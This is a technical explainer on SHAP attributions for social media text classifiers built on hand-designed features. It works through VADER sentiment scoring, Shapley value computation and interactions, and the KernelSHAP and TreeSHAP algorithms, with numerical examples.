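# SHAP explanations of social media text classifiers and how far to trust them

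## Classifiers of posts built on hand-designed features

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories. On social media, it might sort posts by whether they are rumours, whether they are abusive, or whether a person or a bot wrote them. Platforms use classifiers to pick out posts for moderators, and researchers use them to study how people write. Many classifiers return only a label and a probability. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains one prediction at a time by crediting each input with a share of it, using a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players. The shares are easiest to understand when the inputs are hand-designed features, which are numbers a program computes from a post by a rule people chose, such as how many hashtags it has or how positive its words are.

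### From a tweet to a row of numbers

An invented tweet might read "The queue was horrible but my nurse was great! I got my second dose today #vaccine #flu". A classifier built on hand-designed features receives this tweet as a row of numbers instead of words, and a separate small computation produces each number.

The tool for sentiment is often VADER, a list of rated words combined with a few grammar rules. To build the list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of over 9,000 candidate words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 to +4. They kept the 7,500 or so whose average rating was not zero and on which the raters roughly agreed. "Good" is rated 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. In the invented tweet, only "horrible" and "great" have ratings.

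The rules then adjust those ratings. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the exact arithmetic for the version in NLTK, a popular Python library for language. The word "but" halves every rating before it and multiplies every rating after it by 1.5, so "horrible" becomes −1.25 and "great" becomes 4.65. They sum to 3.40. The exclamation mark pushes the sum another 0.292 away from zero, to 3.692. A last formula squeezes the sum S into the range from −1 to +1:

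compound score = S / √(S² + 15)

The result for this tweet is 0.69. Other rules did not apply here. A "not" just before a rated word multiplies its rating by −0.74, a "very" strengthens it by 0.293, and capitals in an otherwise lower-case post strengthen it by 0.733. Hashtags do not affect the score, so "#BAD" is neutral.

VADER's README (in the copy at Ecosyste.ms, *vadersentiment*) gives the usual cut-offs, under which a compound score of 0.05 or more is positive, −0.05 or less is negative, and anything between is neutral. Another copy of the documentation, vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, has 0.5 in place of 0.05. With "and" instead of "but", the tweet would score 0.22, which is positive under the first cut-offs and neutral under the second, so a study that sorts posts by sentiment should state which it used.

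The remaining features are simpler. The tweet has two hashtags and, not counting those, 15 words. Thirteen of the words are distinct, so the type-token ratio, a common measure of lexical diversity, is 13/15. Three are first-person singular pronouns ("my", "I", "my"). Programs like LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) compare each word with dictionaries for categories such as anger or achievement and report the percentage that match. "Great" is on LIWC's list for positive emotion, so the tweet scores 1/15, or 6.7%, in that category.

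| Feature | Value for the tweet |
|---|---|
| VADER compound score | 0.69 |
| Hashtags | 2 |
| Words | 15 |
| First-person singular pronouns | 3 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.87 |
| Positive-emotion words | 6.7% |

The value of a hand-designed feature depends on the tool that computes it. A pronoun count, for example, can come from a word list or from a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Some taggers group "my" with words like "the" instead of with pronouns, so a post with three pronouns, two of them "my", would get a count of one. *LFTK* (Lee and Lee, 2023) collected more than 220 hand-designed features from past research and found that implementations were inconsistent and that the features had no generally accepted names. Tools trained on other kinds of writing may also make mistakes on posts. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of machine-written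 social media text, could not rule out such errors in its own measurements.

The tweet's shortness is a bigger problem, because a second positive word would double its positive-emotion score to 13.3%. LIWC's *How It Works* advises some scepticism towards any text under 25 to 50 words, and most tweets are shorter than that. In the rumour tweets that Butt, Sharma and colleagues (2021) analysed in *What goes on inside rumour and non-rumour tweets and their reactions*, tweets that started a thread averaged 20 words and replies averaged about 15.

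### From the row to a prediction

A decision tree is a flow chart of comparisons. At each branch point, the program compares one feature with a cut-off (for example, it checks whether the compound score is above 0.3) and sends the post left or right until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. Training picks the features and cut-offs so that posts of the same class tend to land in the same leaves.

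A single tree is unstable, so practitioners combine many. A random forest has hundreds of trees, each grown from a random resample of the training posts, with a random subset of features considered at each branch point. If the task is to detect rumours, each tree's estimate is the share of rumours among the training posts in the leaf the new post reaches, and the forest's probability is the average of these estimates. Boosted trees, often implemented with XGBoost, are grown one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each leaf holds a small positive or negative number, and the numbers from the leaves a post reaches add up to a score in log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 0.5 and 1.0 means about 0.73. Both methods classify a post by comparing its probability with a threshold, often 0.5.

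A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a reader can take the weights straight from the model, as Utsa (2026) does in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*. Trees can combine features in ways that a single weight per feature cannot express. For example, three pronouns may count towards one class in a short post and towards the other in a long one. A forest of several hundred trees has no list of weights to read, so people use SHAP instead.

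A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, starts from the words themselves. It represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, revises those lists layer by layer based on the surrounding words, and computes a probability from the result. Training sets all these numbers, and none of them has a name. Swapping two words in the invented tweet gives "The nurse was horrible but my queue was great!", which is now a complaint about a person. Every entry in the table above stays the same, so a classifier that uses only those entries can't tell the two tweets apart, however good its trees are, while a transformer at least receives different inputs.

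### What the features lose, and why people still use them

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) show most clearly how much accuracy classifiers lose by relying on hand-designed features. They had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors to tell the two apart. One detector used boosted trees with features from Lee and Lee's tool; the others were transformers. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written message above a random human one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On single messages, the boosted trees reached 0.858 and the best transformer 0.969. On tweets from a separate collection of AI-run bots, absent from all the detectors' training data, the trees fell to 0.602 and the transformers to about 0.72.

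The feature-based detector also lost more as the imitations improved. When the imitating model had examples of the user's earlier conversations, the detector's AUC dropped from 0.901 to 0.817, while the best transformer's dropped from 0.986 to 0.953. The detector did much better at judging accounts than single messages. Averaging the scores of all of a user's messages raised its AUC on the unfamiliar bots to 0.907, though the best transformer reached 0.989. This fits the warnings about short texts, since counts that are mostly noise in one tweet become more stable over many.

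Some language models do worse than tree-based classifiers. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which Reddit comments a community would vote up, using 75,000 comments from 15 communities. XGBoost, a tree-based classifier, reached an AUC of 0.66 to 0.67 and a transformer trained on the task reached 0.73 to 0.74, but the best result from prompting a large language model was 0.62. The prompted models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, which have all been superseded, so that result is probably out of date. The transformer's lead over XGBoost is also hard to interpret, because XGBoost's inputs included sentence embeddings (lists of numbers from a neural network) and the transformer's included the hand-designed features.

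So using these features lowers accuracy, by a wide margin in the cleaner comparison. People still use them, partly because their names mean something. Utsa defends a model with 13 of them by arguing that a clinician can make sense of "elevated self-focused attention" when it is measured by counting "I" and "my". The features also require little data or computation. VADER, for example, needs no training data, and Hutto and Gilbert designed it to keep up with live streams of posts. Hand-designed features also make a respectable baseline. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a systematic review, reports that models such as random forests had strong baseline performance and were clearly interpretable, but struggled with informal posts whose meaning depends on context.

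A hybrid design adds a neural network's output to the hand-designed features. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of AI-written text that feeds 22 features to XGBoost and shows the user a SHAP value for each. Accuracy was 0.89 with only the 15 style and readability features, 0.87 with only a ready-made neural detector's score, and 0.96 with the full set. I would not conclude from the first two figures that style features work better, since others had trained the neural detector on different data.

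### Who reads the explanations

SHAP explains a single prediction, showing for example how much of a tweet's predicted probability came from sentiment and how much from pronouns. To explain the whole model, analysts average the sizes of these contributions over many posts and rank the features. The ranking can differ from the explanation of an individual post. In the detector of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, the contribution of the top-ranked feature varied widely from text to text, so its rank is a poor guide to any particular prediction.

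A moderator reviewing a flagged post, or the user who wrote it, cares about the prediction for that post. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues argue that such a reader should be able to tell whether several signals support the prediction or only one fragile cue does. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against using their detectors for automatic bans, because the models sometimes mistake people for bots, and want a human to review any punishment.

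Someone validating a model needs to know what it depends on across many posts. Utsa checked this for his own anxiety classifier. Words such as "anxious" and the names of medications appeared in 71.9% of the posts from anxiety forums and 0.7% of the others, so a model could do well just by spotting them. When Utsa masked those words and retrained the model, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by only about 0.6 points from 89.3. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because counts of pronouns and characters barely register such words even without masking. The test also doesn't rule out another shortcut. Many of the comparison posts came from forums like r/AskReddit, where people put questions to strangers, so a low pronoun count there may reflect the forum more than the writer's state of mind.

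Researchers often want to go further and draw conclusions about language or behaviour outside the model. Butt and colleagues used SHAP to find which psychological and readability features separate rumours from other tweets. In *I'll be back*, Kapoor, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to distinguish between Twitter accounts that were normal, suspended, or suspended and later restored. Account creation date and the proportion of retweets ranked above sentiment and emotion scores, and they took this to suggest that most suspensions were not about content. The ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it describes their classifier, not Twitter's reasons, and a sentiment score captures very little of what a tweet says. Goyal and colleagues are more careful, describing their SHAP results as correlations and not as causes of a community's approval.

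### Why the features move together

All of these readers have to contend with correlated features, and the main reason for the correlation is post length. A longer post has room for more pronouns, hashtags and punctuation, so raw counts tend to rise together. Dividing by the number of words only partly corrects this. The type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) still falls as a text grows because, as *Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022) explains, total words accumulate faster than distinct ones. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) finds the same dependence on length in related measures of vocabulary. In a single tweet, where nearly every word is new, the ratio may reflect length more than vocabulary. *Lexical analysis of automated accounts on Twitter* (2018), which uses the ratio to detect bots, acknowledges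 that short tweets may skew it.

Word categories overlap by design, so one word can change several features at once. In LIWC, every anger word is also a negative-emotion word, and "celebrate" counts towards both positive emotion and achievement.

Some features can be calculated from others. Utsa's 13 include both the number of first-person pronouns and their rate per hundred words, so either can be calculated from the other and the word count. They also include VADER's positive, neutral and negative proportions, which add up to 1 apart from rounding, and two measures of overall sentiment from different tools. When he removed all six sentiment features, F1 fell by only 0.65 points. Sentiment may hardly matter for spotting anxious posts, or the remaining features may carry much of the same information. In the second case, a model trained on all 13 could rely heavily on sentiment even though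 removing it makes little difference to F1. The small drop is consistent with both explanations, and SHAP has to divide credit among the features in either case.

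## How a Shapley value divides one prediction among the features

SHAP takes its rule for sharing credit from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Roth, in *Introduction to the Shapley Value*, describes the paper as a proposal to put a number on the "value" of playing a game. In these games, players can work in groups. Given how much every possible group would earn, the problem is to decide how much of the total each player deserves.

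### The division problem

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) illustrates this with a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own no land. The landlord does no work, so neither side produces anything alone. Suppose one peasant can raise a crop worth $60 on the field, and two can raise one worth $90. The landlord and two peasants then have $90 to divide.

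One obvious rule is to pay each person what the group would lose without them. The group would lose $90 without the landlord and $30 without either peasant, so the rule requires $150. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an extreme case in which a group earns 1 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise. The group would lose the whole 1 if any member left, so the rule requires paying every member 1, which is more than the group earns. The rule pays too little when any single member could do the job, because the group would lose nothing if one person left, so nobody gets paid.

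Shapley's solution imagines the players arriving one at a time, with all orders equally likely, and pays each player the average of what they add on arrival. The landlord adds nothing if he arrives first, $60 if second and $90 if third, so he gets $50. Each peasant gets $20. The amounts added total $90 in every order, so the averages do too.

### Turning a classifier into a game

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used this rule to explain single predictions. The players are the feature values of one input, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's prediction for that input and the prediction expected when none of its feature values are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named SHAP and showed that six existing explanation methods have the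 same form, a constant plus one number per feature. In SHAP, the constant is the base value, the model's average output over a set of background posts.

Shapley values are defined for a game, which assigns a number to every coalition, meaning every set of features treated as known while the rest are treated as absent. A classifier is not itself a game, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Most classifiers can't process a row with blanks, so the analyst has to choose a value function, a rule that gives the model's output for each coalition. The usual choice fills the blanks with values from the background posts and averages the resulting outputs, though there is more than one way to pick those values when features are correlated.

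As an example, suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a tweet describes its author's own experience, using only sentiment (S), hashtags (H) and pronouns (P). For the tweet about the nurse and the vaccine, the value function v might give these outputs:

| Known features | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| S | 0.50 |
| H | 0.35 |
| P | 0.40 |
| S and H | 0.55 |
| S and P | 0.80 |
| H and P | 0.45 |
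| S, H and P | 0.85 |

The first row is the base value and the last is the actual prediction, so SHAP has 0.55 to divide among the three features.

### Averaging over the orders

Three features can arrive in six orders. In the order S, H, P, the output rises from 0.30 to 0.50 when we learn the sentiment, then to 0.55 with the hashtags and to 0.85 with the pronouns. The six orders give:

| Order | S adds | H adds | P adds |
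|---|---|---|---|
| S, H, P | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| S, P, H | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| H, S, P | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| H, P, S | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| P, S, H | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| P, H, S | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Hashtags add 0.05 to the prediction regardless of the order in which the features are added. Pronouns add 0.30 if sentiment has already been added and only 0.10 if it hasn't. Each feature's SHAP value is the average of its contributions over all possible orders.

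The table repeats itself, because what a feature adds depends on which features came before it and not on their order. The usual formula avoids the repetition by going through coalitions instead. For feature i, among n features in total, it is a sum over every coalition C that leaves i out:

SHAP value of i = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

Here |C| is the number of features in C, and an exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The second bracket is what i adds to C. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. The members of C can come in |C|! orders, followed by i, and then the remaining features can come in (n − |C| − 1)! orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore describes the weight as a probability.

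Pronouns come first in two of the six orders, directly after sentiment alone in one, directly after hashtags alone in one, and last in two. Their SHAP value is therefore

1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.20,

the same as in the table. With 13 features, as in Utsa's anxiety classifier, there would be 8,192 coalitions and more than six billion orders, so software relies on shortcuts or samples.

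### Four properties

The SHAP values of a post always add up to its prediction minus the base value, because every order starts at the base value and ends at the prediction. In the example, 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.55. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.

Two features get equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them, a property called symmetry. A feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero, which is the dummy property.

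The fourth property is additivity, which means that if one model's output is the sum of two others', each feature's SHAP value is the sum of its values for those two. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) applies this to ensembles. A random forest's probability is the average of its trees' estimates, so a feature's SHAP value for the forest is the average of its values for the trees. With boosted trees, the leaf numbers add up to log-odds, so the SHAP values add across trees on that scale but generally not on the probability scale.

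These properties apply to the value function and may not carry over to the model. For example, a feature the model ignores can still get credit despite the dummy property. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) constructs a case where such a feature gets half the credit, because under the value function used there it provides information about a feature the model does use.

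### What happens to interactions

Sentiment alone raises the output by 0.20, and pronouns alone raise it by 0.10. If the two effects simply added, knowing both features would raise the output by 0.30, to 0.60. The output for S and P is 0.80. The extra 0.20 is their interaction, which appears only when both are known. Perhaps the classifier treats strong feelings as a sign of personal experience mainly when the author also writes "I" and "my".

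Štrumbelj and Kononenko define the interaction of any set of features as what the set contributes beyond the contributions of all the smaller sets inside it. They prove that the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features involved. In the example, hashtags don't interact with the other features, so the gap of 0.55 has four parts: 0.20 from sentiment, 0.05 from hashtags, 0.10 from pronouns, and 0.20 from the interaction between sentiment and pronouns. Sentiment therefore gets 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and pronouns get 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

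The SHAP values alone don't show that there was an interaction. A second classifier could have no interactions, with sentiment adding 0.30, hashtags 0.05 and pronouns 0.20 to any coalition, and still have the same base value, prediction and SHAP values for this tweet as the first. But hiding the pronoun count would lower the second classifier's output to 0.65 and the first's to 0.55. A validator therefore can't use the SHAP values for this tweet to determine whether the model counts pronouns as evidence by themselves.

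This happens because the Shapley value summarises the values of all 2ⁿ coalitions in n numbers, and many different games have the same Shapley values (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, *Beyond Shapley Values*, 2025). *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that with three or more players, two games can have identical Shapley values even though the arrival order that builds up the total fastest differs between them. So the features ranked highest by SHAP value aren't necessarily the few that would get closest to the prediction by themselves.

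Equal splitting can also produce odd results when a model consists almost entirely of interactions between features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies independent features, each of which averages zero. If two features have values 0.1 and 10, the output is 1. Knowing only one of the values leaves the expected output at zero, as in the game where everyone has to take part, so each feature gets 0.5 even though one value is a hundred times the other. The paper concludes that Shapley values match people's intuitions about importance in additive models but can be uninformative in others.

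### What the uniqueness theorem proves

People often justify SHAP by citing a theorem of Shapley's. For any finite set of players, the Shapley value is the only rule that has all four properties in every game that assigns a number to each coalition and zero to the empty one. Subtracting the base value of 0.30 from every row of the example gives the empty coalition a value of zero.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes the main step of the proof, which is to break a game into simple games that each have a nonzero value only when one particular group is complete. The four parts of the tweet's 0.55 are the values of these simple games. In the simple game worth 0.20 when both S and P are known, hashtags add nothing, so they must get zero. Sentiment and pronouns are interchangeable, so their shares must be equal and add up to 0.20, which makes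 them 0.10 each. Each of the other three simple games depends on a single feature, which must get the whole value. Additivity requires each feature's share in the full game to be the sum of its shares in the simple games, so any rule with the four properties gives 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20.

If we didn't require symmetry, other rules would qualify. For instance, we could always use the order S, H, P, which credits sentiment with 0.20, hashtags with 0.05 and pronouns with 0.30. These credits also add up to 0.55, and the rule has the other two properties.

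Lundberg and Lee wrongly claimed that the symmetry condition was redundant. They relied on a different proof of uniqueness, from Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, which replaces additivity and the dummy property with a condition Lundberg and Lee call consistency. It requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's attribution does not fall. Sundararajan and Najmi disproved the claim about symmetry with a fixed order like the one above, which satisfies all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions but gives one of three equal contributors all the credit. Van Batenburg's *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a corrected theorem that requires symmetry. The error does not affect SHAP values, because the formula was always symmetric.

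A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function, and different choices can give different Shapley values for the same model and input. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with a model that multiplies two yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0. Half the rows in the data have both features and half have neither. For a row with both, the output is 1. If we fill in absent values from whole rows, the average output is 0.5, and each feature gets 0.25. If we draw the two features separately, some rows have one feature without the other, the average falls to 0.25, and each feature gets 0.375.

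Sundararajan and Najmi argue that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions, which differ in how they represent absent features. "Meaningless" seems too strong, because the theorem rules out other ways of dividing credit once the table of coalition outputs is fixed. But it doesn't determine which table to use. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider that choice more important, and note that no method of dividing credit can make up for a badly chosen value function. Researchers who defend their SHAP values by citing uniqueness still have to explain how they treated absent features.

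### Reading the result

This tweet's output is 0.55 above the average, and the Shapley rule attributes 0.20 of that difference to the pronoun count, so the pronoun count's SHAP value is 0.20. A negative value would mean that a feature lowered the output on balance.

In the table of coalitions, the output is 0.55 when only sentiment and hashtags are known, so hiding the pronoun count lowers the output by 0.30. The pronoun count's Shapley value of 0.20 therefore does not measure how far the output would fall without that feature.

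| Feature | SHAP value | Fall in output if hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Hashtags | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pronouns | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The falls add up to more than the gap because hiding either sentiment or pronouns removes the whole interaction, while each SHAP value includes only half of it. The difference matters if, for example, the classifier labels a tweet as personal experience when its output is at least 0.5. Hiding sentiment lowers the output from 0.85 to 0.45, which changes the label. Someone who instead subtracts sentiment's SHAP value from 0.85 gets 0.55 and wrongly concludes that the label doesn't depend on sentiment.

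When features duplicate each other, the error goes the other way. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if either input is 1. If we know neither input and all combinations are equally likely, the chance that the result is true is 3/4. Learning either input raises it to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing. Each input therefore has a SHAP value of 1/8, although hiding one alone would change nothing. Two sentiment scores from different tools could behave like this in a classifier of posts. Each would have a positive SHAP value, even though removing either one alone would not change the prediction.

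Hiding a feature is also different from removing something from the post. When the pronoun count is hidden, the value function averages over the counts it might have had. A tweet with no pronouns has a known count of zero, which can raise or lower the prediction like any other value. In Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a logistic regression gives each hashtag a weight of 0.5 in log-odds, and the average post has 1.2 hashtags. The nurse tweet has two hashtags, so its hashtag count gets a SHAP value of 0.5 × (2 − 1.2) = 0.4. In a tweet with no hashtags, the count gets −0.6, the lowest SHAP value it can have.

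## How SHAP values are computed in practice

The example with sentiment, hashtags and pronouns needed eight outputs, one for each coalition. Each extra feature doubles that number, because every coalition can either include the new feature or leave it out, so n features have 2ⁿ coalitions. Utsa's 13 features have 8,192 coalitions, 30 features have about a billion, and the 220 or so features in Lee and Lee's collection have more than 10⁶⁶.

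The model also has to run once for every background post in each coalition, so explaining one post with 13 features and 100 background posts takes 819,200 predictions. That is feasible with a fast model, and the SHAP library, a popular Python package, can do it. SHAP's *Exact explainer* describes one way to save time by ordering the coalitions so that few features change from one to the next, which may let the software skip some predictions.

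If we know nothing about how a model works, computing exact SHAP values takes exponentially many model evaluations, because we can't infer the model's output for one coalition from its outputs for others. Practical methods therefore either sample coalitions and accept some random error, or use the structure of one kind of model to compute the values without listing the coalitions.

### Linear models

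SHAP values are easiest to compute for linear models, because their features don't interact and there is no need to average over feature combinations. Each value is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its background average. In the nurse tweet example, the hashtag count had a weight of 0.5 and a background average of 1.2, so the tweet's two hashtags got 0.5 × (2 − 1.2) = 0.4. If the background posts came from a community that averages three hashtags, the same two hashtags would get 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −0.5. Both values are correct, but they compare the tweet with different posts, so a SHAP value is hard to interpret without knowing the background data.

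Some analysts leave out the average when explaining a linear model. Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, explained a linear classifier of film reviews by multiplying each word's weight by its TF-IDF value, which is a count of the word scaled up if few other reviews contain it. This is the same as setting every average to zero, so a word missing from the review always gets a value of zero. With the real averages, the absence of a common positive word would count slightly against the review. Chen and colleagues show that a zero baseline can be arbitrary, using a model that takes a person's height, weight and gender. A man's gender gets a value of zero if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the model's predictions are identical.

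The library's linear explainer uses the formula above, and SHAP's documentation lists an option that also takes correlations between features into account.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, works on any model. It uses the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. Each coalition is a data point, and the regression predicts the model's output for that coalition as the base value plus one number for each known feature. The Shapley values are the numbers that minimise the weighted squared error while adding up to the prediction minus the base value.

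In the earlier example these were 0.30 for sentiment (S), 0.05 for hashtags (H) and 0.20 for pronouns (P), with a base value of 0.30. They fit the six intermediate coalitions like this:

| Known features | Actual output | Fitted output |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| H | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| P | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| S and H | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| S and P | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| H and P | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The fit is imperfect because sentiment and pronouns interact, and a sum of separate numbers can't represent an interaction. Four outputs are each off by 0.10, for a total squared error of 0.04. Other divisions of the 0.55 give larger errors. For example, crediting sentiment with 0.20 and pronouns with 0.30 gives an error of 0.08.

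The weight of a coalition C is

(n − 1) / [ number of coalitions the size of C × |C| × (n − |C|) ].

With three features, the six coalitions in the table each have a weight of 1/3. With 13 features, a coalition of one has a weight of 1/13 and a coalition of six has a weight of 1/6,006. Of the 8,190 coalitions to fit, the 26 in which only one feature is known or only one is absent carry 35% of the total weight. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so KernelSHAP treats their weights as infinite, which forces the fit to match the base value and the prediction exactly.

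When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample that favours those with high weights. The results can mislead. If the sample contained only S and H from the table, the best fit would give sentiment 0.20 and hashtags 0.05, leaving 0.30 for pronouns. Pronouns would get the whole interaction, because neither coalition shows what sentiment adds once the pronouns are known.

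A simple remedy is to pair every coalition drawn with its opposite, which here means adding the coalition of H and P to match S, and the coalition of S and P to match H. Sentiment adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes last, so the best fit now gives it exactly the right value, 0.30, and the other two values are also exact. Pairing removes all the error here because no more than two features interact, but some error can remain when larger groups interact.

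Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on XGBoost models whose exact SHAP values they could calculate. KernelSHAP with pairs needed the fewest samples to get close on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that estimated each feature separately did best, probably because they used more samples for features whose contributions varied. These adaptive methods also slowed down the least when 100 useless features were added to the smallest dataset. A classifier using most of Lee and Lee's features would probably be closer to the 280-feature case.

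According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP uses 2n + 2,048 samples by default, where n is the number of features. This covers every coalition when a model has 11 or fewer features, so there is no sampling error. With 13 features it covers about a quarter of the coalitions, and with 220 almost none. Running the calculation twice with different random seeds gives a rough idea of the error.

Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, KernelSHAP has by default fitted only the ten features that seem to matter most. With Utsa's 13 features, at least three would get exactly zero whatever they contributed, and their credit would go to the others because the total is fixed. A reader could easily take those zeros to mean that the model ignores the features. Analysts can avoid this by raising the limit.

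Even sampling is too slow for some uses. For fraud detection systems that need explanations within milliseconds, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a separate model to predict SHAP values directly. In the best of their eight versions of SHAP, the model's top-ranked feature matched KernelSHAP's about 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues caution that such predictions are approximate and vary between training runs.

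### TreeSHAP on 100 posts

For random forests and boosted trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP computes SHAP values without sampling. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) credits it with a major role in the SHAP library's popularity. TreeSHAP's two modes treat absent features differently and can give different SHAP values for the same prediction.

As an example, suppose a tree estimates the probability that a post describes its author's own experience. It first checks whether the sentiment is negative. If not, the output is 0.2. If so, it checks whether the post has at least three first-person pronouns. The 100 training posts were:

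| Posts | Sentiment | Pronouns | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Not negative | Fewer than three | 0.2 |
| 10 | Not negative | Three or more | 0.2 |
| 30 | Negative | Three or more | 0.9 |
| 10 | Negative | Fewer than three | 0.5 |

The base value is the average output, 0.44. For a negative post with four pronouns, the output is 0.9, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.46 among the features.

The path-dependent mode needs no background data because the tree stores how many training posts took each branch. The algorithm follows the post's branch when the tree tests a known feature, but takes both branches when the feature is absent, weighting each by its share of the training posts. If only the sentiment is known, the algorithm follows the post to the pronoun test, where 30 of 40 training posts went to the 0.9 leaf and 10 to the 0.5 leaf, so the average is 0.80. If only the pronouns are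 known, 60% of the weight goes to the 0.2 leaf and the other 40% goes through the pronoun test to the 0.9 leaf, so the average is 0.48.

The second mode is marginal SHAP, which the library calls "interventional". It draws the absent features from the background posts regardless of the known ones. If only the sentiment is known, the pronoun count can come from any of the 100 posts, 40 of which have three or more pronouns. The average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. If only the pronoun count is known, the average is again 0.48.

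| | Path-dependent | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Output with only sentiment known | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Output with only pronouns known | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| SHAP value of sentiment | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SHAP value of pronouns | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For the same post and model, pronouns get twice as much credit in the marginal mode as in the path-dependent mode. The whole difference comes from the first row. Negative posts in this dataset tend to have many pronouns, so in the path-dependent mode, knowing that the post is negative already makes a high pronoun count likely, and the actual count adds little. The marginal mode does not account for this correlation.

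### How TreeSHAP avoids listing the coalitions

In the marginal mode, TreeSHAP compares the explained post with one background post at a time. Filling in absent features from a single background post produces a mixture of two rows. The mixture reaches a given leaf only if certain features come from the explained post and certain others from the background post. Once the algorithm has counted the features on each side, a short formula gives each one's share of the leaf's output. It adds up these shares over the leaves and then averages over the background posts. In the example, the comparisons give:

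| Background posts | Sentiment | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| 50 not negative, few pronouns | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 not negative, many pronouns | 0.70 | 0 |
| 30 negative, many pronouns | 0 | 0 |
| 10 negative, few pronouns | 0 | 0.40 |
| Average over all 100 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The bottom row matches the marginal values calculated from coalitions. The table also shows where the 0.14 comes from. Pronouns get credit only when the background post has few of them, and they get more when that post is also negative.

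The running time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of background posts. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 posts chosen at random. In the path-dependent mode, the running time doesn't depend on the number of background posts, and for each tree it grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth. A tree six levels deep with 64 leaves takes on the order of 2,300 steps, and a forest of 500 such trees takes about a million. The total number of features has little effect on the running time, since no path in these trees can test more than six.

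The library also offers a faster approximation that uses only the order in which the tree tests the features. In the example, the output rises from 0.44 to 0.80 at the sentiment test and from there to 0.90 at the pronoun test, so sentiment gets 0.36 and pronouns get 0.10, compared with path-dependent Shapley values of 0.39 and 0.07. The documentation warns that the approximation gives too much weight to features tested further down the tree.

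### Two trees with the same predictions

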